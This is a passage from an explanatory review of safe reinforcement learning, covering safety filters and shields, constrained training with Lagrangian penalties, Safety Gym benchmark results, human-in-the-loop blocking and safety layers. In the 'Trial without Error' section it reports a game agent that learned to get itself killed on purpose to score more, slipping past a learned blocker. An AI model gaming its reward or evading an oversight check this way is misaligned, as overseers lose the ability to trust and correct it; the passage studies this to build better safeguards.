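Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, a small car drives to a fixed target while avoiding four pillars and staying inside a square wall. In the Circle task, the car earns reward for driving fast and close to the edge of a circle without crossing a wall.

They built two filters, both with a learned fallback policy. The value-based filter uses a neural network to estimate whether the car would be safe, and hands control to the fallback if not. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allows the action only if the car comes almost to a stop without a violation. A stationary car is safe in these tasks, so this check guarantees safety.

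Agents with each filter learned using soft actor-critic, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The first baseline was soft actor-critic without a filter, and the second was Constrained Policy Optimization, a constrained reinforcement learning method. Each method ran five times with different random seeds, and the main comparison was after 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

The rollout-based filter had no violations on either task in any run. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either baseline. On Goal, the two filtered agents earned nearly identical rewards, which matched or exceeded those of plain soft actor-critic. Constrained Policy Optimization was well behind at 100,000 steps and caught up only with much longer training. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter earned clearly more than all the others. It also learned faster, probably because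 the filter kept it from wasting attempts on the many crashes that high speed near the wall causes in unfiltered training.

These results are good evidence that filtering need not hurt an agent in practice, but they don't show that safety required no loss of performance. Training with plain soft actor-critic already discouraged violations, since each one ended the episode and cut off further reward. Nobody measured the highest reward an unrestricted driver could get, so the size of the unavoidable loss is unknown.

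The training budgets also exclude the filter's training. Learning the fallback took 2 million steps, 20 times the main budget on Goal and about 13 times the budget on Circle, and the violation counts cover only later training. Developers can reuse a filter for other tasks with the same car and hazards, which would spread those steps over several tasks. The comparison with Constrained Policy Optimization is even weaker, because its networks had 64 units per layer while the others had 256.

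### What an over-cautious filter costs

Neither filter in the experiment was perfect. Oh and colleagues note that the exact method for computing the largest safe set becomes impractical above about six continuous state variables, and the car's observations have 40 or more. Engineers must therefore approximate, and they usually prefer to err towards blocking too much.

A small grid example shows how much that can lower performance. A robot starts at A1 and delivers a parcel at A5, moving one square at a time up, down, left or right. The square at A3 is a loose plank over a pit, and the robot falls in on one crossing out of ten. A delivery earns 10 points, and γ is 0.9.

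| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | start | | plank | | delivery |
| B | | | | | |
| C | | | | | |

A perfect filter blocks only moves onto the plank. An over-cautious filter also blocks moves onto A2, A4 and B3, the three squares that share an edge with the plank.

| Filter | Best route left | Moves | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | over the plank | 4 | 5.90 |
| Perfect | through B3 | 6 | 5.31 |
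| Over-cautious | through C3 | 8 | 4.30 |

The unavoidable loss is 0.59 points. The over-cautious filter loses another 1.01 points by closing squares that are completely safe. If the building had no row C, the robot would have no route under this filter and would earn nothing.

More training can't recover the lost points. The argument about the two equations still applies, but the filter now outputs only the actions it permits, so the agent converges on the best policy that uses only those actions. Once the robot has learned the route through C3, it need never trigger an override, so its intervention rate can be zero. The loss in the override formula can also be zero, because removing the filter wouldn't change what this robot does, but the excess cost is still 1.01.

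A measure of over-caution therefore has to look at what the best safe policy would have done. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, provide one. In their method, a backup policy takes over during training whenever the agent's action is too much riskier than the backup's own. The learning algorithm treats each takeover as the end of the episode, with a penalty, and the agent later runs without the filter. If each step earns between 0 and 1 point, then

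V(best safe policy) − V(trained policy) ≤ 2P ÷ (1 − γ) + ε

Here ε is the shortfall from imperfect training, and P is the discounted probability that the best safe policy would at some point try an action the filter blocks. If P is 2 percent and the discount factor γ is 0.99, over-caution lowers performance by at most 4 points out of a possible 100.

The bound is useful only when P is small. In the grid, with the delivery rescaled to 1 point, the bound is about 15, while the actual loss is 0.10. The bound is this loose because it must also hold when a blocked action was the only way to any reward, as it would be in the building without row C.

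Wagener and colleagues also prove that, among the safest filters in the class they study, the one based on exact risk values leaves the agent the most room to explore. A better estimate of risk can therefore reduce the alignment tax without making the agent less safe.

### Rules that allow a small risk

The robot on the polished floor loses 1.5 points to avoid a one-in-a-million accident. Its operator might prefer a rule that allows a small probability of failure, but a perfect filter may not exist for such rules. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a five-state problem.

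Suppose a lift takes a robot to the first or second floor with equal probability. On each floor the robot can choose a safe action or a dangerous one that always ends in failure, and the rule allows failure on at most half of all trips. A policy that takes the dangerous action only on the first floor obeys the rule, and so does one that takes it only on the second. A policy that takes it on both floors fails every time, so it breaks the rule.

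Suppose the robot chooses the dangerous action on the first floor. The filter cannot determine what the robot would have done on the second. If it blocks the action, it interferes with a policy that obeys the rule. If it allows the action, it must block the dangerous action on the second floor, which interferes with another policy that obeys the rule. Either way, the filter rules out a permitted policy, which may be the one with the highest reward.

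A shield can stay safe by assuming the worst about the situations it doesn't see. When Heck and colleagues tested such a shield, it permitted only the same actions as a classical shield that ignores the risk allowance, so allowing some risk brought no benefit. They had more success with a shield that starts out strict and, after each episode, begins to permit the agent's blocked choices if the worst-case risk stays within the limit. This shield was significantly more permissive and still safe, but it can need a very long record of past choices. The order in which it permits choices also matters, since a choice of little value can use up risk allowance that a better one would need later.

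Despite the impossibility result, a filter can enforce a safety rule without losing more reward than the rule itself requires. It needs to let through only one of the best policies, so it can block many others without reducing the reward. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this by having the agent choose how to allocate its risk allowance along with each action. The closer the shield's estimate of the lowest achievable risk is to the true value, the closer the agent's reward comes to the best that the rule allows, and an exact estimate closes the gap completely.

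### Safe starts, fixed dynamics and training with the filter

Oh and colleagues' theorem also requires every episode to start in the safe set. This was easy in their simulations because they placed the car inside the wall and away from the pillars. It is harder to ensure when a person hands over control mid-task. If someone switches the parcel robot to automatic when it is already moving too fast to stop before the stairs, the filter can brake but can't prevent the fall.

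A third assumption is that the environment and the filter stay the same over time. Suppose the robot's brakes wear down to half their strength. At 32 centimetres from the edge, it can then stop in time only from speeds up to 0.57 metres per second, but a filter designed for new brakes still allows 0.8. The theorem permits engineers to design for worn brakes from the start, because its safe set can allow for any disturbance within known limits. The robot would then drive more slowly than necessary while its brakes were good, so uncertainty about the machine would lower its performance.

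Filters that adapt can avoid some of that performance loss. Tomashevskiy's filter tightens its threshold as traffic gets denser, and Wagener and colleagues suggest using new data to make a filter less cautious during training. But when the filter changes, the same proposed action in the same state can have different results at different times, and the convergence part of the theorem no longer applies automatically. Engineers can sometimes fix this by adding whatever the filter depends on, such as the remaining safety budget, to the state the agent observes.

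Even with everything fixed, the guarantee applies only to the end result of learning and sets no limit on how long learning takes. It relies on convergence proofs for methods such as Q-learning with a separate table entry for every state and action. These proofs don't generally extend to the large neural networks that engineers use, so the evidence for those networks is experimental.

Finally, the theorem applies only if the agent trains with the filter in place and keeps the same filter afterwards. Oh and colleagues describe the agent's training as "agnostic" to the filter, meaning only that the agent isn't told about it. The filter still changes the results of the agent's actions, and the agent learns from those results which routes earn reward. If engineers add the filter only at deployment, the theorem gives no limit on how much its corrections could lower performance.

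## What does it cost to train an agent under safety constraints?

Constrained training changes the policy itself so that the agent seldom proposes unsafe actions. On standard benchmarks, agents trained this way lose between a fifth and nearly all of the reward that unconstrained agents earn. Part of that loss comes from weak learning algorithms and would disappear with better ones. Constrained agents also violate the constraints while they learn, and comparisons of finished policies don't count those violations.

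### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process combines an agent's states, actions and rewards with the probability that each action leads to each next state. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c for every step and a cost budget d. The task is then to find the policy π that gives

the highest J_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here r is the reward, E is the average over many runs and Σ sums over the steps. Benchmarks often drop the discount factor γ and total the rewards and costs of an episode.

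The parcel robot has a budget of 0.1 line crossings per delivery. It earns 4.48 points if it cuts the corner, which crosses the line once, and 4.30 if it takes the careful route, which never crosses it. The best policy within the budget cuts the corner on one in ten deliveries, chosen at random, and earns 4.32 points on average. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy for a constrained problem may need this kind of randomness, because a mixture of behaviours can use up a budget exactly.

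### The Lagrangian method

Most constrained agents learn with the adjustable penalty weight λ described earlier, which researchers call the Lagrangian method. The weight acts as a price on violations, and each round of training has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost J_C.
2. Improve the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using r − λc as the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual design, in which one network estimates future reward and another estimates future cost.
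3. Replace λ with λ + α(J_C − d), or with zero if the result is negative. The step size α controls how fast the price moves.

We set α = 0.05 and assume, for simplicity, that the robot fully relearns its route after every change in λ. Cutting the corner gains 0.176 points, so it is worthwhile whenever λ is below 0.176.

| Round | λ | Better route | Cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | cut the corner | 1 | 0.045 |
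| 2 | 0.045 | cut the corner | 1 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.090 | cut the corner | 1 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.135 | cut the corner | 1 | 0.180 |
| 5 | 0.180 | careful | 0 | 0.175 |
| 6 | 0.175 | cut the corner | 1 | 0.220 |
| 7–15 | 0.220 down to 0.180 | careful | 0 | 0.175 |
| 16 | 0.175 | cut the corner | 1 | 0.220 |

From round 6, the pattern repeats every ten rounds, and the robot cuts the corner in one of them. The average cost is therefore exactly 0.1, but no single round's policy has that cost. If developers stop training after round 15, they get a robot that never cuts the corner, but one more round gives them a robot that always does, at ten times the budget. Real agents change their policies gradually, which usually makes these swings smaller but doesn't remove them.

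The example also shows why a fixed penalty works badly. The robot cuts every corner if λ is below 0.176 and none if it is above. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports much the same result for a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. With a penalty of 1, the robot left the safe zone far too often, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot-control models that take in images and written instructions, uses an adjustable weight for this reason.

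The update rule for λ also matters. In one experiment, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) added 0.01 to λ after each episode that broke the constraint and subtracted 0.01 after each one that didn't. Under that rule, λ holds steady only when about half of all episodes break the constraint. The paper reports that agents trained this way reached their goals safely less often than agents trained with the standard rule.

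### Constrained Policy Optimization

Under the Lagrangian method, only the final policy is supposed to meet the budget. Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy along the way to come close, so that a robot could learn outside a simulator. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), works out a new penalty from scratch at each update:

1. Run the current policy and estimate how small changes to its parameters would affect reward and cost.
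2. Find the change that raises reward the most while keeping the predicted cost within the budget. The new policy must also stay within a distance δ of the old one, because the predictions hold only nearby.
3. Check the proposed change against the collected data, and shrink it until the estimated cost fits the budget.
4. If no change that small can bring the cost within the budget, ignore reward for this update and just reduce cost.

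The paper proves that if each update solves the problem in step 2 exactly, then

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε ÷ (1 − γ)²

where ε measures how much the new policy's choice of action can change expected cost in the worst state. This guarantee is very weak at ordinary settings. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε as low as 0.1, the bound lets the cost exceed the budget by 140. An agent that paid a cost of 1 at every step forever would only reach 100.

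The algorithm did better than the bound suggests, holding the cost close to the budget on all the running and collecting tasks that Achiam and colleagues tried. A Lagrangian baseline often over- or under-corrected on these tasks. For instance, the four-legged robot's cost jumped when the robot learned to run, because λ couldn't rise fast enough. Starting λ at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within budget but substantially lowered its reward.

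### Why a budget on average cost permits failures

Suppose the constraint allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, the usual figure in benchmarks. One robot brushes against an obstacle for 25 steps in every episode. Another has no unsafe steps for 39 episodes, then spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth in a danger zone. Both average 25, so they count as equally safe under the constraint. Tomashevskiy makes the same point about bursts of unsafe driving, and argues that constrained training should reduce the number of unsafe actions an agent proposes while a runtime filter stops the rest.

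Engineers can choose a stricter quantity to limit. If they assign a cost of 1 only when the robot falls, the undiscounted budget becomes a limit on the probability of a fall. With a limit of 0.001 per delivery and 200 deliveries a day, a robot that meets the limit could still fall about once every five days. Engineers can also limit conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst few percent of episodes. For the worst 5 percent, that average is 25 for the first robot above and 500 for the second.

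In theory, an agent that meets a budget of zero never incurs a safety cost, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is always zero. But learning algorithms meet their budgets only approximately, and changing the budget doesn't fix that.

### What the benchmarks show

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of tasks for constrained agents. Three simulated robots (a point, a car and a four-legged "Doggo") each drive to goals, press buttons or push a box past hazards, at two levels of difficulty, which makes 18 tasks. Safety is measured by counting the steps with any unsafe contact. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei set the limit at 25 such steps per 1,000-step episode and trained agents for 10 million steps, or 100 million for Doggo. They compared PPO and TRPO, two widely used algorithms, with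 Lagrangian versions of both and with CPO. The scores below are averages over all 18 tasks, scaled so that ordinary PPO scores 1.

| Method | Reward | Cost above budget | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Compared with its own unconstrained version, each Lagrangian method removed nearly all of the excess cost and lost 70 to 76 percent of the reward. CPO kept far more reward but didn't meet the budget, so its smaller loss of reward didn't come with the same safety. Ray and colleagues point out that CPO's result contradicts the earlier results of Achiam and colleagues, and they attribute the difference to approximation errors that arise on harder tasks. They also left out a learned failure predictor that the original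 experiments used as an extra margin.

Much of the reward that the Lagrangian methods lost was probably avoidable. On Doggo's tasks, PPO-Lagrangian earned no reward, although ordinary PPO learned to walk and score well. Because the constrained robot failed to learn to walk safely, its score is little guide to how much reward safe walking could earn. The filtered agents' high scores in the test by Oh and colleagues also suggest that agents can avoid obstacles without losing so much reward.

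*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended the suite, again with a cost limit of 25. On six velocity tasks, where simulated walkers and swimmers earn more reward by moving faster but face a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian cut costs by 98 percent and reward by 45 percent. Much of that lost reward must be unavoidable, since the rule forbids what earns it. On the 20 navigation tasks, the same method kept only about 36 percent of PPO's reward on average and still exceeded the cost limit on six of them.

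Results on individual tasks varied widely around the average. PPO-Lagrangian earned about 19 percent less reward than PPO on the Circle tasks and about 94 percent less on the Button tasks. In some cases, the constrained agent earned more than PPO. When the point robot pushed a box, a related penalty method called RCPO stayed within budget and earned 5.3 times as much reward as PPO, so PPO must have been far below the highest possible reward on that task. A percentage of PPO's reward is therefore a poor measure of how much reward is lost to safety constraints unless PPO has learned the task well.

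Newer algorithms have recovered some of the lost reward. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) matched or beat the rewards of other constrained methods on both velocity and navigation tasks and stayed within the safety budget throughout. With two of the walkers, it got more reward than the other methods with almost no constraint violations, so those methods must have been giving up more reward than the constraint required.

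Stricter safety is still hard to learn. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compared methods on Safety Gymnasium with the aim of avoiding violations altogether. PPO-Lagrangian often collapsed to poor reward, poor safety or both. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian were safer on some of the harder tasks, but mostly with negative rewards. The paper's own method had the best balance of safety and reward, but no method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. *CRAX* (2026), a newer and faster benchmark, still counts a policy as safe if its average cost is below 25.

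### Are the comparisons fair to constrained training?

Defenders of constrained training can object, with good evidence, that these benchmarks mostly measure unstable algorithms and careless tuning. Ray and colleagues tuned their settings by hand and warned against reading the results as the best each algorithm could do. Ji and colleagues compared their own code with earlier implementations of the same algorithms. On the velocity task with a simulated humanoid, CPO earned 71 percent of PPO's reward in their version, 36 percent in another and 5 percent in a third, all within budget. A researcher who used the third version as a baseline would have concluded that the safety constraint eliminated nearly all the reward.

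A PID controller, a standard engineering device, partly remedies the instability. It sets λ from the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and how fast the excess is changing, so λ can react before the cost goes far over budget. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, it gave rewards similar to PPO-Lagrangian's during training and fewer severely unsafe episodes, but it wasn't reliably better on individual tasks. When the car drove to goals, the PID version earned 3 percent of PPO's reward with a cost 2.5 times the budget, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 43 percent and stayed well within budget. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), which tests agents on practical operations research problems, also found controller-based methods less consistent than TRPO-Lagrangian.

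So the published losses are better read as upper estimates of what a constraint requires. They still indicate the burden developers will face in practice, because that burden includes tuning. Each new setting requires another training run, and each run outside a simulator causes more violations.

### The cost of safe exploration

An agent that learns by trial and error usually has to do something unsafe before it can learn to avoid it. Safe exploration is the problem of learning without causing that harm. The costs of safe exploration are separate from the reward a finished policy gives up, but *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies report only the final policy's reward and cost.

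Ray and colleagues also recommended measuring the cost rate, the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. A run that used exactly its budget throughout would have a rate of 0.025. That allows 250,000 unsafe steps over 10 million steps, and 2.5 million over Doggo's 100 million. Unsafe steps do no real damage in a simulator, but with a real robot, the damage belongs in T, the one-off cost of safety training in the break-even formula. Constrained training can also take longer, as CPO did in the test by Oh and colleagues.

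Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady run, even though the steady run is clearly preferable.

### A person who blocks every catastrophe

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, asked whether an agent could learn without a single catastrophe if a person watched it. They used three Atari games and defined a catastrophe in each: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A player can avoid all of these with a last-moment correction, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the game.

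The method has three stages:

1. For about 4.5 hours, a person watches every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chooses a catastrophic action, the person blocks it, substitutes a safe one and gives the agent a penalty.
2. A classifier, the Blocker, learns from these decisions to predict which actions the person would block. Saunders and colleagues set its threshold low, accepting more false blocks in order to avoid misses.
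3. The Blocker takes over from the person, and the agent trains at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker stays in place permanently.

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Supervised agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well, and blocking their catastrophic actions did not visibly slow their learning. Other agents were penalized for catastrophic actions but could carry them out once the person had stopped watching. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones but never completely stopped causing them.

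Saunders and colleagues traced this in Pong to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. Even after the blocked agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten. When they stopped its learning and made it always choose its most probable action, it attempted no catastrophes. An agent that keeps learning therefore needs a permanent safeguard, even if it once behaved perfectly.

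The Blocker worked less well in Road Runner. Agents can score more in that game by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level, so training rewarded deaths that the Blocker didn't recognise. After 16 million frames, one agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, or about 100 deaths per million frames, which is fifty times lower than the rate of 0.005 without oversight.

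The authors also estimated how the labour would grow:

human time = t × ρ × N

The human labour required is t × ρ × N, where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic example, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so the labour came to about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the danger zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from this more careful agent would take about 110 days of continuous watching, or 333 eight-hour shifts. The labour grows as the agent gets safer, because the person has to watch more harmless behaviour to see each mistake.

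"Trial without Error" estimates that a person would have to watch for at least a year to train an agent on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms that agents explore slowly. It concludes that its version of the method would not scale, and suggests ways to cut the time. For example, the person could watch only when the agent approaches danger or enters unfamiliar territory, or the agent could seek out catastrophes early so that the Blocker gets its examples sooner.

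Later researchers have mostly tried to make each intervention more useful. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) adds demonstrations, where the person first shows the agent how to do the task. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several further methods. ThriftyDAgger estimates novelty and risk to decide when a person should step in, much as Saunders and colleagues had suggested. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a penalty, so it can learn even if the person's correction is not especially good. HIL-SERL stores the corrections and reuses them in later training.

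According to *UniIntervene++*, most such systems still rely on the operator to watch the agent and decide when to intervene. *UniIntervene++* gives both tasks to a second learned agent, which also chooses the correction and decides when to hand back control. A person steps in only as a last resort. This could save a great deal of labour, but an intervention agent that is still learning can miss dangers, as the Blocker did.

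### A safety layer between training and filtering

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) replaces the human overseer with a small calculation. A safety layer filters the policy's output both during training and afterwards, moving each proposed action to the nearest one that it predicts to be safe. The layer's model comes from data, so engineers don't have to write down the physics.

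The model predicts a safety signal, such as a temperature, one step ahead:

next signal ≈ current signal + g · a

Here a is the action, a list of numbers, and g is a list of sensitivities that a small neural network computes from the current state. If the prediction exceeds the limit C, the layer subtracts a multiple of g from the action:

corrected a = a − kg, where k = (current signal + g · a − C) ÷ (g · g)

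Suppose a data centre is at 24 degrees with a limit of 25. One more unit of computing load adds 2 degrees and one more unit of fan speed removes 1, so g = (2, −1). The agent proposes increasing load by 1.0 and fan speed by 0.5, which would bring the temperature to 25.5. The excess is 0.5 and g · g is 5, so k = 0.5/5 = 0.1. The layer changes the increases to 0.8 for load and 0.6 for fan speed, which brings the temperature to exactly 25 degrees. This formula assumes only one limit matters at a time.

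Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent moved a ball towards a shifting target inside a box, and in the other two it steered a spaceship between walls. Over ten runs per task, the agents with the layer never broke a constraint, and they learned faster than agents without it. On the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the layer learned a useful policy. The others kept crashing before they could reach the target and find out that it earned a reward. Videos of training show the layer correcting the agent less often as the agent learned to avoid the walls on its own.

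The count of zero violations excludes the episodes used to collect data for the model. Before each task, an agent took random actions for 1,000 episodes, each of which ended at a time limit or at a violation. Dalal and colleagues argue that a real plant could collect such data without harm, because operators can set a cautious limit and have a conservative backup controller take over when the system reaches it. That is reasonable, but the efficiency lost under the backup controller should then count toward the method's alignment tax.

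The layer also looks only one step ahead, so it suits systems in which one or a few corrections can still prevent a failure. To allow for momentum, Dalal and colleagues began correcting before the real boundary. In a box one unit wide, the layer started pushing the ball back when it came within 0.1 units of a side. A heavier or faster machine would need a wider margin, which would put more safe space off limits and lower the best reward the agent could earn.

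## Does a safety filter cost less if the agent trains with it?

A safety filter usually costs less if the agent trains with it, because the agent can learn plans that the filter won't interrupt. The reduction varies widely. In one test of cruise control, training with the filter cut the cost by 39 percent, but in a computer game it made almost no difference. Agents trained this way can also come to depend on the filter and do badly without it. Most of the evidence dates from 2021 to 2024 and comes from small simulated tasks.

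### How a late filter spoils a plan

Suppose the parcel robot learns its routes without a filter. It estimates that a delivery is worth 4.5 points through the short corridor and 3.0 by the detour, so it takes the corridor. Engineers then add a filter that makes an emergency stop at the stairwell on every corridor trip, which lowers the corridor's value to 2.4 points. The detour is now the better route, but the robot still uses its old estimates, so it keeps taking the corridor and triggering the stop. If it had trained with the filter, it would have learned to take the detour or, better still, to slow down early enough to avoid the stop.

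Repeated corrections can also make a machine move jerkily. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes "chattering", in which a controller repeatedly pushes towards a limit and the filter pushes it back. The controller wastes effort on movements the filter will never allow.

The theorem of Oh and colleagues sets no limit on these losses, because it covers only agents that train with the filter.

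### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews 47 papers on filters that guarantee safety and sorts the methods by how they change an agent's actions.

Masking removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Suppose the parcel robot would drive fast, at medium speed or slowly with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If driving fast is unsafe, the mask divides the other two probabilities by their sum, which raises them to 0.6 and 0.4. Replacement lets the agent choose any action but swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one, which may be random or a fixed fallback such as braking. Projection, which the permissive filter uses at the stairwell, swaps an unsafe choice for the safe action nearest to it.

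The replacement method affects what the agent experiences in training. Suppose a robot is on a walkway with a drop on each side. It can move sideways at any speed from −1.0 to 1.0 metres per second, but only speeds from −0.8 to 0.8 are safe. Early in training it picks speeds evenly at random, so a fifth of its choices are unsafe. With projection, a tenth of its movements are at exactly 0.8 and another tenth at exactly −0.8, so it gets far more practice at the limits than at any speed between them. With a fixed fallback, a fifth of its movements are stops. Random replacement spreads that fifth evenly over the safe speeds, which gives the agent varied experience but makes it harder to follow a promising plan.

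For masking, Krasowski and colleagues multiply every speed the robot chooses by 0.8, so it still explores evenly. Their version works only if the safe range has the same midpoint as the full range. If the drop is only on the right, every speed from −1.0 to 0.8 is safe, but the mask must still limit the robot to speeds between −0.8 and 0.8, which blocks the safe speeds below −0.8.

Masking also requires the filter to work out a large set of safe actions before the agent chooses, and projection requires solving an optimisation problem. Replacement with a fixed fallback only requires checking one action and having one safe response ready, so it may be the only practical option when decisions must be fast and the situation is complex.

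Krasowski and colleagues tested the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a small drone steady. All the methods prevented every violation. Replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, which is surprising because projection interferes less with each action. Both tasks reward keeping still, so a cautious replacement action may also have helped the agent do the task. A fallback that stops the agent would hurt performance more for a delivery robot, which has to move to do its job.

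*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) found a similar advantage for replacement. Run time assurance is an aerospace term for safety filtering. The researchers trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, varying the filter, the learning algorithm and the use of penalties. A filter that switched to a backup controller at the last moment generally produced better agents than one that made small corrections earlier. The researchers think the late switch gave agents more freedom to explore.

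### What the agent learns from an override

When the filter overrides the agent, the machine carries out a different action from the one the agent proposed. Suppose a robot proposes a speed of 1.0, the filter reduces it to 0.8, and the robot earns a reward r. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record this step for the learning algorithm.

| Method | Action in the record | Reward in the record |
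|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.0 | r |
| Penalty | 1.0 | r minus a penalty |
| Safe action | 0.8 | r |
| Both | 1.0, and separately 0.8 | r minus a penalty for 1.0, r for 0.8 |

The safe-action record is accurate, but it doesn't suit every algorithm. PPO is an on-policy algorithm, so it is designed to learn from actions that its current policy chose. Soft actor-critic is off-policy, so it can also learn from actions from elsewhere, such as a filter. In the pendulum task, Hamilton and colleagues found that soft actor-critic agents did as well with safe-action records as with the other kinds. PPO agents with safe-action records scored 851 out of 1,000 with the filter and 307 without it, while the other PPO agents scored about 988 either way. In one version of the docking task, PPO agents with safe-action records never docked.

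### Five controllers with early and late shields

The most direct comparison of early and late filtering comes from Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*. They used five simulated systems:

- **Random walk:** reach a finishing line before time runs out, using slow, cheap steps or fast, expensive ones.
- **Bouncing ball:** keep a ball bouncing for 120 seconds with as few hits as possible. A hit works only when the ball is at least 4 metres up.
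- **Cruise control:** follow another car as closely as possible without crashing.
- **Voltage converter:** turn 10 volts into 15, stay within half a volt of the target and switch as little as possible.
- **Oil pump:** keep the oil in a tank between two limits as demand varies, and keep the volume low to reduce wear.

To build a shield, Brorholt and colleagues divided each system's possible states into small cells. They simulated every action from several points in each cell and noted which cells the system could reach. Then they repeatedly discarded any cell where no action was sure to lead to a remaining cell. The shield permits every action that keeps the system within the remaining cells.

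The simulations cover only sample points and can miss a dangerous transition, so the shield does not guarantee safety. With enough sample points, however, the ball's shield had no failures in a million runs with an agent that acted at random. It took 19 minutes to build, compared with 41 hours for a shield based on a rigorous analysis of the same system.

Brorholt and colleagues then compared agents with no shield, agents that got the shield only after training, and agents that trained with it. In training, the first two groups also received a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for each safety violation. They trained each kind of agent ten times and tested each trained agent on 1,000 runs. With low penalties, the unshielded agents had the lowest costs but broke the safety rules. Higher penalties made them safer but didn't guarantee safety. Among the shielded agents, those that trained with the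 shield generally had lower costs than those that got it after training.

For cruise control, the researchers also tested whether choosing replacement actions more carefully could help an agent whose shield was added late. When the shield blocks an action, several safe ones may remain. The baseline picked one at random, while the alternatives picked one to minimise interventions, to minimise cost or to match the agent's own preference.

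| Cruise-control agent | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Late shield, random safe action | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Late shield, fewest interventions | 11,791 (+3.7%) | 11.43 (−15.3%) |
| Late shield, lowest cost | 10,768 (−5.3%) | 17.43 (+29.1%) |
| Late shield, agent's preference | 11,493 (+1.1%) | 14.55 (+7.8%) |
| Trained with the shield | 6,912 (−39.2%) | not reported |

(The paper prints the cost change for the agent's preference as −1.1 percent, but its own figures give an increase.)

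Training with the shield lowered the cost by 4,459, while the best choice of corrections lowered it by 603, about 14 percent as much. Most of the excess cost therefore came from the driving plan, which better corrections couldn't fix. Using the agent's own preferences to choose corrections worked no better than choosing at random, probably because the agent had learned those preferences without the shield. They rank each safe action as if the agent could drive freely afterwards.

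The corrections that reduced the loss in task performance also increased the number of interventions, and those that reduced interventions made the loss larger. The number of interventions alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a filter reduces performance.

The 39 percent may overstate the lasting advantage of early shielding. The late-shielded agent in the table had trained for 12,000 episodes with a violation penalty of 10, and a different penalty might have produced a better driver. The shield also speeds up learning, so the gap could shrink with longer training.

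### Where early filtering gains less

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested agents on a two-player version of the game Snake, in which each snake tries to eat its own apples first or cut the other off. The shield estimates the chance that a move will lead to a collision within the next few moves, assuming the safest play afterwards. A strict shield blocks moves with more than a 1 percent chance of collision, and a looser one blocks those above 50 percent. Some agents also received a penalty of 100 points for each blocked move. After training, every agent played 1,000 games with the strict shield and 1,000 without one.

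| Training | Wins with the shield | Wins without it |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 906 | 698 |
| Strict shield, penalty | 919 | 776 |
| Looser shield, penalty | 925 | 741 |

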